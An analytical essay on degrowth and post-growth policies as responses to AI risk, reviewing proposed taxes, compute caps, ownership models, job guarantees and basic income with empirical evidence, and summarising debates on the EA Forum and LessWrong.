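A limit on economic growth would need the consent of far more governments than a limit on AI, because a few companies in two countries dominate AI. But a limit on growth would be less dangerous to try alone. If a country grew by 1% a year for a decade while a rival of equal size grew by 3%, the rival's economy would end up 22% larger, and the country could still reverse its policy. An AI company that stopped for a decade would probably lose its business.

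## The policies proposed and the evidence for them

A government that accepted the case for degrowth would still need particular laws. O'Neill and colleagues list eight problems that AI poses and suggest post-growth policies for each of them. This table adds how each policy is meant to work:

| Problem | Policy | How it is meant to work |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace workers | Job guarantee, shorter hours, basic income or free public services | AI's productivity gains pay for useful jobs, more free time or an income without a job |
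| Rising inequality | Progressive taxes, maximum income or wealth | Limits on fortunes also limit the power that comes with them |
| Rebound effect | Resource caps, taxes on environmental damage | Total use cannot exceed a limit, or wasteful uses become too expensive |
| Arms race between technology companies | Democratic ownership, not-for-profit companies | Companies no longer have to pursue profit and market share |
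| Unequal power between countries | AI as a global commons, international development, new measures of progress | Countries share control of AI and its benefits |
| Undemocratic decisions | Citizens' assemblies, direct and economic democracy, several overlapping authorities | The people AI affects help to decide what it is for |
| Loss of meaning | Job guarantee, limits that communities set for themselves, less emphasis on paid work | People find purpose in useful jobs, care and learning, and decide together how much is enough |
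| Alignment | Economic reform, satisficing, tools instead of agents | Developers stop passing on the goal of endless growth |

O'Neill and colleagues propose these policies without testing them. They suggest economists could use existing models that combine the economy and the environment to compare AI scenarios. Most of the policies are much older than the current concern about AI, so the best evidence for them usually comes from work that isn't about AI.

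Steffen Lange and Matthias Schmelzer, who published "The case for AI degrowth" in October 2026, had proposed a programme for the whole economy the year before. Writing about Europe's long slowdown in *Beyond Growth*, Lange and Schmelzer (2025) argue that Europe would struggle to restore fast growth and that neither digital technology nor policies to raise demand could make such growth environmentally sustainable. They recommend redistribution, sufficiency and economic security instead.

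### A target for average income

The most detailed recent plan for limiting growth in rich countries comes from the World Inequality Lab, which Thomas Piketty helps coordinate. In *Global Justice Report*, Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) propose that average income reach €5,000 a month per person in every country by 2100. This figure is a national average, not a maximum wage, and the plan allows incomes within a country to vary on a scale of 1 to 5.

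The plan's "growth cap" would limit growth to 0 to 0.5% a year in the richest regions, such as North America and Oceania, where average income is already €4,590 a month. Sub-Saharan Africa, where average income is €290 a month, would grow by 3 to 4% a year. Working hours would fall worldwide from about 2,100 a year to about 1,000, and many jobs would move into education and health. The plan is closer to a steady-state economy than to degrowth, because average income would not fall in any region.

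Chancel and colleagues also modelled smaller economies. In every case they assumed that the world gives up fossil fuels quickly. "Sectoral change" means moving consumption towards services such as education, as well as changing diets and letting forests grow back.

| Average income per person in 2100 | Warming without sectoral change | Warming with sectoral change |
|---|---|---|
| €60,000 a year (the plan) | 2.2°C | 1.8°C |
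| €45,000 | 2.1°C | 1.7°C |
| €30,000 | 2.0°C | 1.7°C |
| €15,000 | 1.9°C | 1.5°C |

They conclude that targeted sufficiency can limit warming more than uniform degrowth, since a world with incomes of €60,000 and sectoral change warms less than one with incomes of €15,000 and no sectoral change. But few degrowth advocates want to shrink every industry equally, so a fairer comparison is within the last column, where halving income from €60,000 to €30,000 avoids about 0.1°C of warming. That is a small benefit for so large a cut, at least if the model is right about how little energy and material the growing services need. Parrique (2026), in *A response to the World Inequality Lab*, calls the modelling ambitious but criticises it from the standpoint of ecological economics.

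The proposed taxes may matter more for AI than the average does. The World Inequality Lab's *Chapter 2. How to Get There* proposes a global wealth tax that would start at about €1.1 million per adult and rise to 20% a year for people with more than about €550 million. A global income tax would start at about €149,000 a year and reach 90% at about €110 million. People could pay the wealth tax in shares, which would go to a World Sovereign Fund that would own about a tenth of the world's capital.

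Suppose the founder of an AI company owns shares worth €10 billion and their price stays the same. After five years of the tax she would have €3.3 billion left, and after ten years €1.1 billion. This would greatly weaken one person's control over a powerful technology. But income from the fund's investments, including its stakes in AI companies, would provide three quarters of the money for the plan's spending on climate, schools and hospitals by 2050, and all of it by 2100. The people running the fund would therefore have a reason to want AI companies to make large profits. The World Inequality Lab says the fund could accept lower returns for environmental or social reasons, but that payments to countries might then have to fall.

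Such high rates have precedents. After the Second World War, Germany taxed the largest fortunes at 50% and Japan at 90%. The top rate of US federal income tax averaged 81% between 1930 and 1980, and the World Inequality Lab says that such rates did no measurable harm to productivity growth. These examples show that governments can tax the rich heavily, but they are weaker evidence for a permanent world tax, because the post-war wealth taxes were exceptional and people could often pay them over many years.

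The strongest objection is that countries may refuse to join. Chancel and colleagues consider a coalition with or without the United States and China. Without those two countries, the tax would not reach most of the owners of the leading AI companies.

### Rewarding firms for treating people well

Pueyo wants to keep competition but change which firms win. His main example is the common good balance sheet, developed by the Austrian writer Christian Felber. A firm fills in a matrix of social and environmental performance indicators, and ideally an independent auditor checks it. Customers, lenders and public bodies can then favour firms that do well. Pueyo suggests adding an indicator of how dangerous a firm's software is.

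For the generous firm in the earlier example to grow as fast as its rival, buyers would have to favour it enough to pay about 5% more for the same goods, assuming its yearly sales equal its capital. The firm earned 12 for every 100 of capital and paid out 7, so it grew by 5% while its rival grew by 10%. To grow by 10% and still pay out 7, it would have to earn 17.

A 5% premium is realistic for some shoppers, but many others will switch to a cheaper product. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label*, tested the label on coffee in 26 American supermarkets. Sales of the two most popular bulk coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried the label. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when its price rose by 8%, but a 9% increase cut sales of the cheaper one by about 30%.

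Rewarding good behaviour is harder for AI customers than for coffee customers, because many AI customers are businesses that will lose sales if they buy a worse model. In Pueyo's neoliberal scenario, firms eventually buy almost everything from one another, so hardly any human customers remain to do this. The balance sheet would have to take effect well before then.

Another weakness of the danger indicator is that a firm may not know how dangerous its software is, even though it knows how much it pays its workers. It also has a reason to understate the danger. Pueyo also expects some informal supervision as values change, because the friends and colleagues of anyone building dangerous AI would be more likely to notice and intervene. That would help most where the work needs many people, as training a leading model still does.

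### Caps and taxes on energy and computing

O'Neill and colleagues propose two ways to deal with the rebound effect. The first is a resource cap, which is a physical limit, for example on the energy that data centres may use. The second is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others, so that they use energy only when it is worth the full cost. Caps and taxes have different effects when technology improves.

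Suppose AI companies use 100 units of energy to produce 100 units of output, and then efficiency doubles. Under a cap of 100 they can produce at most 200. Under a fixed tax, the energy cost of each unit of output halves, and customers respond by buying more. If energy is the only cost, and ε measures how strongly customers respond to price, energy use becomes

**100 × 2^(ε − 1)**

| ε | Output with a fixed tax | Energy use with a fixed tax | Output with a cap of 100 | Energy use with a cap of 100 |
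|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 141 | 71 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 | 200 | 100 |

When customers respond strongly, energy use rises by 41% under the tax. The government could prevent this by raising the tax. If energy costs 10 cents a unit, including 5 cents of tax, the tax would have to rise to about 7.6 cents. It would have to rise again with each further improvement, and governments find repeated tax increases difficult. The main advantage of a tax is that companies know what they will pay, whereas under a cap the price of a permit can rise suddenly when demand does.

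Energy is also only one of the costs of AI. If it makes up a tenth of the cost of a chatbot's answers, a tax that doubled the price of energy would raise the total cost by only 10%. A tax on chips or computing time would have more effect.

The European Union's emissions trading system is good evidence that caps can work. It limits total emissions from power stations and large factories and lets companies trade permits. *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system on carbon emissions and economic performance* (Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, 2023) compared regulated sites with similar ones outside the system and found that it had cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012, with no significant loss of profits or jobs. Permits were cheap for much of that time because governments had issued too many, so a tighter cap would probably have cut emissions further.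 Companies reduced their pollution without shrinking, which supports capping the harm itself rather than output.

A cap on energy would limit AI's capabilities much less. If the energy efficiency of AI chips keeps improving at its recent rate, the same electricity could power almost nine times as much computing after six years. Developers also find ways to get the same performance with less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 512 over six years. If both trends continued, a constant supply of energy would support about 4,500 times as much effective computing after six years.

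The real increase would probably be smaller, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods. But regulators would still have to tighten a cap every year to keep AI at a safe level. The "compute budgets" that O'Neill and colleagues mention come closer to what safety requires, because a regulator could limit the largest training runs without restricting weather forecasting. A general energy cap might restrict other uses more than the largest training runs, because if the government auctioned a fixed supply, the companies training the most powerful models could outbid almost everyone else.

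A Pigouvian tax on existential risk has a different problem, which is that nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe well enough to set the rate. Suppose a training run has a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people. The expected loss is 8,000 lives, and if a life is worth $10 million, the company should pay $80 billion. If the chance is one in a billion, it should pay $80 million. The first tax would stop almost any project, while a large company could easily afford the second. Given this uncertainty, a ban or a safety standard makes more sense than a tax for this kind of harm.

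### What happened when governments limited data centres

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when existing ones were using about 7% of its electricity. It lifted the pause in January 2022 and at first allowed only a few efficient projects. Many developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. According to the research firm DC Byte, capacity there grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to well over 1,000 by 2024, including sites that were still planned or under construction.

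Singapore's restrictions gave companies a strong reason to consider Johor, from which they could still serve the same customers. But the pause did not cause all of Johor's growth. Johor also had cheaper land and power, and much of the growth came after 2022, when demand for AI was rising everywhere.

Ireland's grid operator said in 2022 that it did not expect to connect more new data centres around Dublin until about 2028. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because companies that already had contracts kept expanding. Some developers asked for gas connections to generate their own power. A limit on new connections therefore takes years to slow growth and may push companies towards dirtier energy.

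Moving a data centre can increase emissions. Suppose a country blocks new data centre capacity, and generating electricity in the neighbouring country emits 1.5 times as much carbon dioxide per unit. If more than two thirds of the blocked capacity moves there, total emissions are higher than if the first country had allowed it. For someone worried about superintelligence, moving the computers achieves nothing unless it causes a delay, because a model trained in Johor is as capable as one trained in Singapore.

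O'Neill and colleagues say that a cap could apply to consumption as well as production, which would deal with part of the problem. A Singaporean bank that rented computers in Johor would then use up some of Singapore's allowance. The government would need suppliers abroad to report how much energy each customer used, and the limit would still not cover customers in other countries. None of this matters to a neighbourhood that only wants to protect its water supply, because it achieves its aim even if the project moves elsewhere.

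### Ownership and OpenAI's history

O'Neill and colleagues hope that nonprofit or democratic ownership would weaken the arms race between AI companies. The closest thing to a test is OpenAI, which its founders made a nonprofit in 2015 so that it would not need to earn a financial return. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it.

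In 2019 OpenAI decided that it needed far more money than donors would give. It created a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investment. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and reportedly about $10 billion more in 2023.

The board tried to use its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

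The board had not dismissed Altman to slow down AI development, so the episode was not a clear test of safety against profit. But a board that cannot replace its chief executive would struggle to enforce a slowdown he opposed. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of its shares.

Nonprofit control did not remove competitive pressure on OpenAI, which still needed computers and talented staff while other companies were bidding for both. But this does not show that a fully nonprofit industry would fail in the same way. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft was ready to hire them, and its investors could compare it with profit-seeking rivals. Both pressures would have been weaker if a law had required every leading laboratory to be a nonprofit. The research would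 then depend on donors or governments for money, which might slow it considerably, an outcome that supporters of a pause would welcome.

Worker cooperatives are another form of democratic ownership, and O'Neill and colleagues expect them to reduce job losses from automation. *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) compared Italian cooperatives with ordinary firms. Wages in the cooperatives were about 14% lower and varied more, while employment varied less. The members seem to have accepted lower pay to keep one another in work. This is encouraging for, say, a cooperative of translators deciding how much of their work to give to AI.

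The evidence is less encouraging for a cooperative of AI engineers, who would share the profits of building powerful AI among themselves while exposing everyone else to the risk. OpenAI's staff were not its owners in this sense, but many had shares, and in 2023 the staff overwhelmingly supported the chief executive over the board that was supposed to represent humanity. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that everyone has a stake in AI, which leads them to consider national or international development as well.

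They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who finds it insane that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. But he wants a government project largely to keep the United States ahead of China. A national laboratory would end competition between a country's companies but might worsen competition between countries, because generals would have more say and the work would be more secret.

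An international laboratory avoids this if the main rivals join. The usual model is CERN, where European countries have worked together since 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. But CERN's discoveries have little immediate military or commercial value, and it publishes them. A laboratory for superintelligence would have to keep its most dangerous results secret, and its members would have to trust one another not to copy them. They would also have to stop anyone else from building superintelligence, which would mean they had already agreed to most of an AI pause.

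### Jobs, working hours and basic income

O'Neill and colleagues prefer a job guarantee to a basic income. They worry that people who received money without work would be secure but lack purpose, and they would rather use the gains from AI to pay for work in mental health, education or restoring the environment.

Researchers have tested a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, Austria. The town includes Marienthal, where a famous 1930s study described how unemployment had left people listless. From October 2020, the regional employment service offered a paid job to every resident who had been out of work for a year or more. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the programme in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2022). They put 62 people into pairs with similar characteristics and randomly chose one person from each pair to start first. The others started in February 2021. They also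 compared the town with similar towns.

Those who started first had higher incomes, more structure to their day, more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose. Their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the town almost disappeared. These results support the claim that work gives people more than money, although the experiment had no group that received the same income without a job. The programme was also small, and its participants were people whom employers had passed over. If AI could do nearly everything better, participants might know that their jobs existed only to keep them busy, and such jobs might not give them the same sense of purpose.

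Shorter working hours would share out the work left after automation. If machines did half of the work people do now, everyone could keep a job by working half as long. But workers would keep their current incomes only if output per hour doubled and employers passed on the gain.

Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025) studied a four-day week without loss of pay in *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*. They followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries for six months, along with 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. At the 141 organisations, the average week fell by about five hours, burnout fell by a little under half a point on a five-point scale, and job satisfaction and health improved. These organisations had volunteered, so they probably included few employers who expected a shorter week to go badly.

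It is less clear that shorter hours create jobs. France cut its standard week from 39 to 35 hours around 2000. Chemin and Wasmer (2009) compared most of the country with Alsace-Moselle, where local public holidays made the cut smaller, and found no significant difference in employment. When an hour of work becomes more expensive, employers may buy machines instead of hiring, and better AI would make it easier to replace workers this way.

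A basic income would go to everyone, with or without a job. Sam Altman helped fund one of the largest American experiments on the idea, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly chose 1,000 people with low incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payments reduced the share of people in work by about two percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. In a related paper, the team reported that stress and mental health improved in the first year but the improvement then faded.

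The results do not support the fear that people will stop working altogether, or the hope that cash will permanently relieve distress. The reduction in work would hardly matter if AI did most of the work anyway. The cost would matter more, since paying $12,000 a year to each of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States would take about $3.1 trillion, or more than a tenth of GDP. Some of this would come back in taxes from people who did not need it, but under degrowth the government could not count on a growing economy to pay for the rest.

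These trials all took place in growing economies, of which the participants were a tiny part, and the money for their wages or payments came from outside the group. The trials can show how people react to a job, a free day or a monthly payment, but not whether a whole country could afford these policies during degrowth, or whether its AI companies would behave differently.

### Who would support these policies

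Pueyo hopes economic elites will help, since superintelligence threatens to replace them too. Under his alternative, they would gradually lose their privileges but live much better than if AI firms took everything.

Events since 2018 have supported only part of Pueyo's argument. Some leaders of AI companies now call for a slower pace, but they want agreements that leave them in charge of their companies, and they still hope for faster economic growth. Postwachstum (2025), a German post-growth blog, quotes Altman calling degrowth dumb and dangerous. Someone who believes AI safety and fast growth are compatible can accept Pueyo's warning but reject his remedy.

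Redistribution would also have opponents beyond the handful of people who run AI companies. Chancel and colleagues calculate that 85 to 95% of people in rich regions would gain money from their plan by 2100. But in the first year, non-billionaires would pay more wealth tax in total (6.1% of world GDP) than billionaires (4.2%). Between 4 and 7% of people in the richest regions would owe the tax at some point before 2050, and many of them are lawyers, doctors and business owners with political influence. The World Inequality Lab itself warns of "fierce opposition from beyond just the ultra-rich".

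Workers who lose their jobs might be more willing allies. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue that rapid automation could produce enough anger to bring about an international ban on advanced AI research. They are responding to three philosophers who had suggested using AI accidents for the same purpose. Accidents are unpredictable, and companies can present them as faults that engineers will fix. Mass unemployment is harder to explain away, and unions already know how to organise across borders.

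The anger would have to come quickly, because if jobs disappeared slowly, people would find other work or blame themselves for failing to retrain, and governments could calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that supporters of a ban might have to favour faster automation for a while and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labour protections, taxes on the use of AI, and basic income.

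The ban's dependence on anger conflicts with the post-growth programme, because a job guarantee that worked as well nationally as it did in Gramatneusiedl would remove much of that anger. O'Neill and colleagues want both to protect people from the consequences of AI and to limit AI itself, and success with the first could weaken support for the second. However, people with secure incomes may be more willing to vote for limits, because they have less need for the jobs and tax revenue promised from a new data centre. Neither paper offers evidence about which effect is stronger.

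Letting people lose their livelihoods to frighten them into supporting a ban is also hard to defend. Sterri and Skjelbred call the strategy ethically dubious, but less so than allowing accidents, because people usually accept that firms may replace workers with machines. They also admit that it could backfire, since unemployed experts might help terrorists misuse AI and angry voters might turn to authoritarian leaders who refuse to cooperate with other countries. Anyone who had encouraged automation would have little credibility when they turned against it, so some supporters of the strategy would have to push for automation while others organised the backlash. The plan might collapse if the public found out.

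Dangerous AI might also arrive before the unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will keep paying for better models only if the existing ones earn money, so widespread automation should come first. This argument was more convincing when AI companies had to sell products to raise each round of funding. If AI systems start to do much of the work of improving AI, a company could make rapid progress while most offices still run as before.

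Public support for degrowth is higher than its reputation suggests when survey questions describe the policies. Krpan, Basso, Hickel and Kallis (2025) surveyed people in Britain and the United States for *Assessing public support for degrowth*. About four in five Britons and nearly three in four Americans supported the whole proposal when the survey described it without naming it. Adding the name reduced support somewhat, and far fewer people supported "degrowth" when they saw only the word. Hickel and Kallis are leading advocates of degrowth, so the wording of the description deserves attention. People may also support a plan for more equality and better public services in a survey but oppose it when a government tells them what they will have to give up.

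Limits on AI are popular without any reference to degrowth. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025. About 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe, and 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. These views may be as weakly held as those about degrowth, since the survey did not ask people to give up a medicine or a pay rise in return. But a politician who wants to restrict AI can already appeal to a majority, and would gain little by also asking it to support a smaller economy.

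## How effective altruists and rationalists have received the case

Effective altruists have debated degrowth mainly on the EA Forum, and rationalists have debated it less often, on LessWrong. Most of the posts treat degrowth as an environmental policy and mention AI briefly or not at all. These discussions can't show how common a view is in either community, because most readers never comment and those who do often feel strongly about the subject.

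### Bruers's argument for clean technology

In *The case against degrowth*, a 2021 post on the EA Forum, the economist Stijn Bruers argues that campaigning for degrowth is ineffective and may do harm. He starts from an equation for environmental impact:

**Im = P × A × C × T**

P is population, A is GDP per person, C is the resources used per dollar of GDP, and T is the damage per unit of resources. Suppose a country of 10 million people has a GDP of $40,000 per person, uses one kilowatt-hour of energy per dollar, and emits 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. It emits 80 million tonnes a year, and halving any one of the four factors would halve its emissions.

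Bruers argues that T is the factor that can fall furthest. It can fall almost to zero because nuclear and renewable energy emit very little, whereas no government can bring population or income close to zero, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how little energy an economy can use. He adds that more than half of the world's environmental impact occurs outside high-income countries, so halving incomes in rich countries would reduce the total by less than a quarter.

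This is a good argument about where emissions cuts must eventually come from, but degrowth advocates mostly worry about how fast the cuts happen. Bruers says that emissions per person, including those from imports, fell by about 25% in almost all high-income countries in the 15 years after 2005. At that rate, about 1.9% a year, a 95% cut would take about 156 years. In the comments he imagines research doubling the reduction to 50% every 15 years, but a 95% cut would still take 65 years.

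Bruers also argues that growth would pay for clean technology research. The world spends less than 0.1% of GDP on it, so if GDP grew by 10%, governments could more than double that budget with 1% of the increase. But that 1% is only 0.1% of GDP, and a country without growth could find that much by spending slightly less on something else. His better reason to worry about research under degrowth is that some of its supporters want to ban nuclear power and genetic modification and to halt some scientific research.

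Some of his other objections use degrowth advocates' own reasoning against them. They say that extra income does less for wellbeing as people get richer. He replies that it also does less environmental damage, so a maximum income would reduce emissions by less than they expect. They also say that efficiency savings lead to more consumption, but he argues that a ban on advertising could do the same, because companies would save money and lower their prices. He also notes that no country has raised wellbeing while its GDP fell. Degrowth depends on this being possible, although the lack of examples is partly because no country has tried.

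One commenter complained that Bruers had not made a fair attempt to present the best arguments for degrowth. The commenter thought this mattered because most effective altruists already seemed to favour growth and would be inclined to agree with Bruers. Bruers answered that the case for degrowth was obvious, since less economic activity does less damage, and that he had looked for evidence that it was the most feasible and effective approach but found none. The complaint was partly justified. Bruers spends a section on reducing the population, for example, which most degrowth advocates do not want. When someone else suggested a debate between experts, a reader proposed the economist Tyler Cowen to defend growth but did not know enough about degrowth to suggest an opponent.

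Research on AI safety follows a similar logic to Bruers's. It aims to make each AI system less dangerous instead of reducing the number of systems, much as clean energy reduces the emissions from each unit of energy. But wind turbines and nuclear reactors already exist, and engineers can measure their emissions, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence, let alone shown that one is safe. Someone could therefore agree with Bruers about emissions and still want to pause AI.

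### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

Cremer and Kemp, who both worked at research centres devoted to existential risk, criticised the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates it. This approach combines the beliefs that technology should take people beyond their biological limits, that the best future is the one with the greatest total wellbeing, and that the effects of our actions on the distant future can matter more than anything else.

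Cremer announced the paper on the EA Forum in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. One commenter thought the paper covered too many subjects, including "arguments for degrowth". A second asked where these arguments were, since the paper never mentions economic growth. A third pointed to a passage saying it was unclear why people who value virtue, freedom or equality should find a future without industry abhorrent. The third commenter found it abhorrent because almost half of all children might die in such a future. The second conceded the point about industry but said that the paper's other passages were about stopping particular technologies, such as AGI, and that nobody calls it degrowth when governments are banned from using facial recognition, as they are in many places.

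Cremer and Kemp want people to consider bans and moratoriums on dangerous technologies, and they object that Toby Ord's influential book *The Precipice* recommends research on safe AGI instead of delaying or stopping AGI. They cite as a precedent a 1976 treaty against changing the weather for military purposes, which the United States had tried to do during the Vietnam War. They also see no reason why developing defences against asteroids would require humanity to develop every dangerous invention as well. These arguments support an AI pause, but a country could pause AI without producing or consuming less.

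Cremer and Kemp's paper weakens one objection to degrowth. Under a definition of existential risk that Bostrom proposed, it would be an existential catastrophe if technology permanently stopped advancing, even if people lived well and sustainably for another billion years. Anyone who accepts this definition has to oppose a form of degrowth that permanently ended technological progress. Cremer and Kemp think few people would consider such a future as bad as extinction. If they are right, an end to technological progress would not in itself be a catastrophe, but rich countries would still need a reason to shrink their economies.

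The episode is also a reason not to treat silence on the forum as agreement. Cremer wrote in the post that some senior researchers tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders, and that others privately agreed with the paper but did not want their names connected with it. Several people who award grants to effective altruist projects replied that they welcomed such criticism. Both accounts could be true, since people may fear a penalty that no funder intends to impose. In 2024 Cremer and Kemp republished the paper as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

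### A proposal to ignore GDP

In 2022 an EA Forum member defended something close to post-growth. Like Vogel and Hickel, the author thought rich countries were cutting carbon dioxide emissions too slowly. The post also argued that growth in rich countries had not decoupled from material use at all, if one counts the materials used abroad to make their imports. It cited a United Nations projection in which resource extraction in Europe and North America nearly doubles between 2015 and 2050, despite greater efficiency and a carbon tax of $573 a tonne. The author concluded that rich countries should pursue wellbeing within ecological limits and not care whether GDP rises or falls. Costa Ricans, for example, are about as satisfied with their lives as Americans, on a third of the income.

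One commenter replied that people in 1960 could have said rich countries had grown enough, and would have missed all the improvements since. Another thought a strict cap on carbon emissions would make the argument about GDP unnecessary, because the economy would grow or shrink as needed to stay within the cap. The author largely agreed about carbon but wanted limits on materials too. The two disagreed less than the words "growth" and "degrowth" suggest, since both wanted to limit the damage directly.

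The author had more trouble defending the post's claim that poor countries would benefit because rich countries would pay fairer prices for their exports. A commenter found this implausible, and the author admitted not knowing how to prevent unemployment in countries that depend on exporting clothes. A reader had searched the post-growth literature for a detailed answer and had not found a convincing one. Another reader doubted that countries could end poverty and protect the planet while growth continued, but doubted even more that they could do so while rich economies shrank.

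Only one reply considered the effect of growth on AI. The commenter, who had more sympathy than most effective altruists for the view that growth in rich countries does harm, believed that AI and engineered pandemics are much more dangerous than climate change. The commenter concluded that the direct effect of growth on those two dangers probably matters more than any effect it has through the climate, so anyone deciding whether growth in rich countries is good should study the direct effect first. This advice is sound for anyone who accepts the ranking of dangers, but the direct effect may still be small, because the computing power used to train AI grows far faster than the economy. Yudkowsky's doubts about growth in 2013 also came from considering its effect on AI.

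### The comparison between degrowth and an AI pause

A 2024 EA Forum thread compared an AI pause with degrowth in rich countries. Its author was baffled that effective altruists treated the two so differently, since critics call both undesirable and impossible. In the author's view, effective altruists dismiss degrowth in the same way they complain that other people dismiss the danger from AI.

A commenter replied that each proposal depends on different facts. The author answered that the comparison was about how effective altruists behave, and that they treat degrowth much as Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who rejects the fear of extinction, treats the danger from AI. The commenter had a point, since someone could dismiss a ban on asbestos and a ban on bread in the same words and be right only about bread. But the author was accusing effective altruists of carelessness, and also had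 a point, since it would be careless to dismiss the asbestos ban without looking into asbestos.

The most informative reply came from a commenter who thought climate change very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. The commenter expected ordinary progress in technology and policy to bring a switch to clean energy, and thought degrowth would probably kill many more people than it saved. But they would support degrowth policies that seemed likely to help if climate change had more than a 10% chance of causing doom within about 12 years. The disagreement was therefore about the facts, since the commenter accepted that a country could be right to shrink its economy to avoid a disaster.

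The original poster replied that climate change was not the only problem, because humanity was in dangerous territory for most of the planetary boundaries, which are estimated safe limits on environmental pressures such as species loss and fertiliser pollution. The poster also thought a danger could be large enough to justify degrowth without being strictly existential, and that effective altruists had made little effort to find out whether this one was. But crossing a boundary does not show how likely a permanent collapse is, and the poster gave no estimate to compare with the commenter's 10%.

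Some of this disagreement is about values, so better estimates would not settle all of it. Suppose an ecological disaster killed a billion people and civilisation then recovered. Someone who cares only about people alive today would consider this about an eighth as bad as the extinction of all eight billion. Someone who also counts every future generation would consider extinction far more than eight times as bad. The two could agree about climate science and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing each disaster.

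### Losses and forgone gains

The same commenter thought degrowth much less feasible politically than an AI pause, because people hate losing what they already have, and a pause would only deprive them of future progress. Fear of extinction might also persuade them to accept more drastic policies. The author liked this point but replied that if the danger was large enough, effective altruists should support degrowth even if it was harder to achieve.

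The argument about loss is a plausible factual claim about voters. It applies best to proposals that would reduce people's incomes. The World Inequality Lab's plan would not lower average income in rich regions, so on average people there would also be giving up future gains. Its taxes would still take a great deal from the rich. An AI pause could also feel like a loss to people whose savings or jobs depend on the continued growth of AI companies.

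A comment on LessWrong gave a better version of this argument. The commenter opposed degrowth as a response to climate change because people now depend so heavily on energy that billions would die without it. But the commenter argued that if people had understood the danger of fossil fuels at the start of the Industrial Revolution, they could have used them briefly and switched to other sources as soon as possible. Growth would have been slower, but people would probably have suffered less overall. The commenter thought society was at a similarly early stage with AI and could still do without it. This is an argument for acting soon, because the more hospitals and factories rely on advanced AI, the more a pause would resemble degrowth.

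The comment replied to a post about why people who work on AI safety and people who build more powerful AI belong to the same community, while environmentalists and oil companies do not. According to the post, both groups of AI researchers want a technological utopia and think AGI is the best way to reach it. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to make AGI safe.

The post divides environmentalists into three groups by their attitude to energy. The first wants to make fossil fuels cleaner and gets on well with the industry. An expert on pipeline safety might later found a fracking company. The second wants abundant energy from other sources. The third, degrowth environmentalists, does not share the goal of abundance. AI safety researchers resemble the first group, and some have started AI companies. The author wants more people to resemble the second group, by working directly on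 curing diseases or colonising space without assuming they need AGI.

This comparison suggests that a person can want a much richer world and still reject the technology that is expected to create it fastest, a position that tends to be obscured in the 2024 thread. But the comparison is weaker in one respect. Solar panels do the same job as a coal plant, whereas nobody knows whether ordinary medical research could cure ageing as fast as a superintelligence might, so people who refuse AGI may have to wait much longer for what they want.

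### The objection about $10,000 a person

Another critic in the 2024 thread calculated that world income, shared equally, would give everyone about $10,000 a year, which is less than the US federal poverty level. Degrowth seemed to this critic to mean that everyone would live as poor Americans do now. Others called this a caricature. The thread's author added that serious degrowth scholars only want rich countries to consume less and share more, and do not want less prosperity or fewer people.

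The critic's figure was somewhat low. In 2023 world GDP per person was about $13,000 at market exchange rates, and about $23,000 after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, though much of GDP goes to investment and public services instead of household spending. The comparison with the poverty level also works only for people who live alone. A family of four with $10,000 each would have $40,000, which is above the official 2024 American poverty level of $31,200 for a family that size.

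The critic was still right that sharing a fixed world income would cost rich countries a great deal. In this invented example, one billion people start with $60,000 a year each and seven billion start with $18,000, and total world income never changes:

| Income per person in poorer countries | Income per person in richer countries | Change in richer countries |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | $60,000 | None |
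| $20,000 | $46,000 | −23% |
| $22,000 | $32,000 | −47% |
| $23,250 | $23,250 | −61% |

Every extra $1,000 per person in the poorer countries costs $7,000 per person in the richer ones, because the poorer countries have seven times as many people.

Degrowth advocates can reply that they want to limit materials and energy, not income, so incomes could rise within the same limits if production became cleaner. But this reply depends on decoupling income from the use of materials and energy, which many of them argue is happening too slowly to rely on. The more pessimistic they are about decoupling, the closer their proposal comes to the one in the table. Free public services could make the loss of income easier to bear, since a person who no longer pays for healthcare or a car needs less money. Nobody in the thread tried to estimate how much easier.

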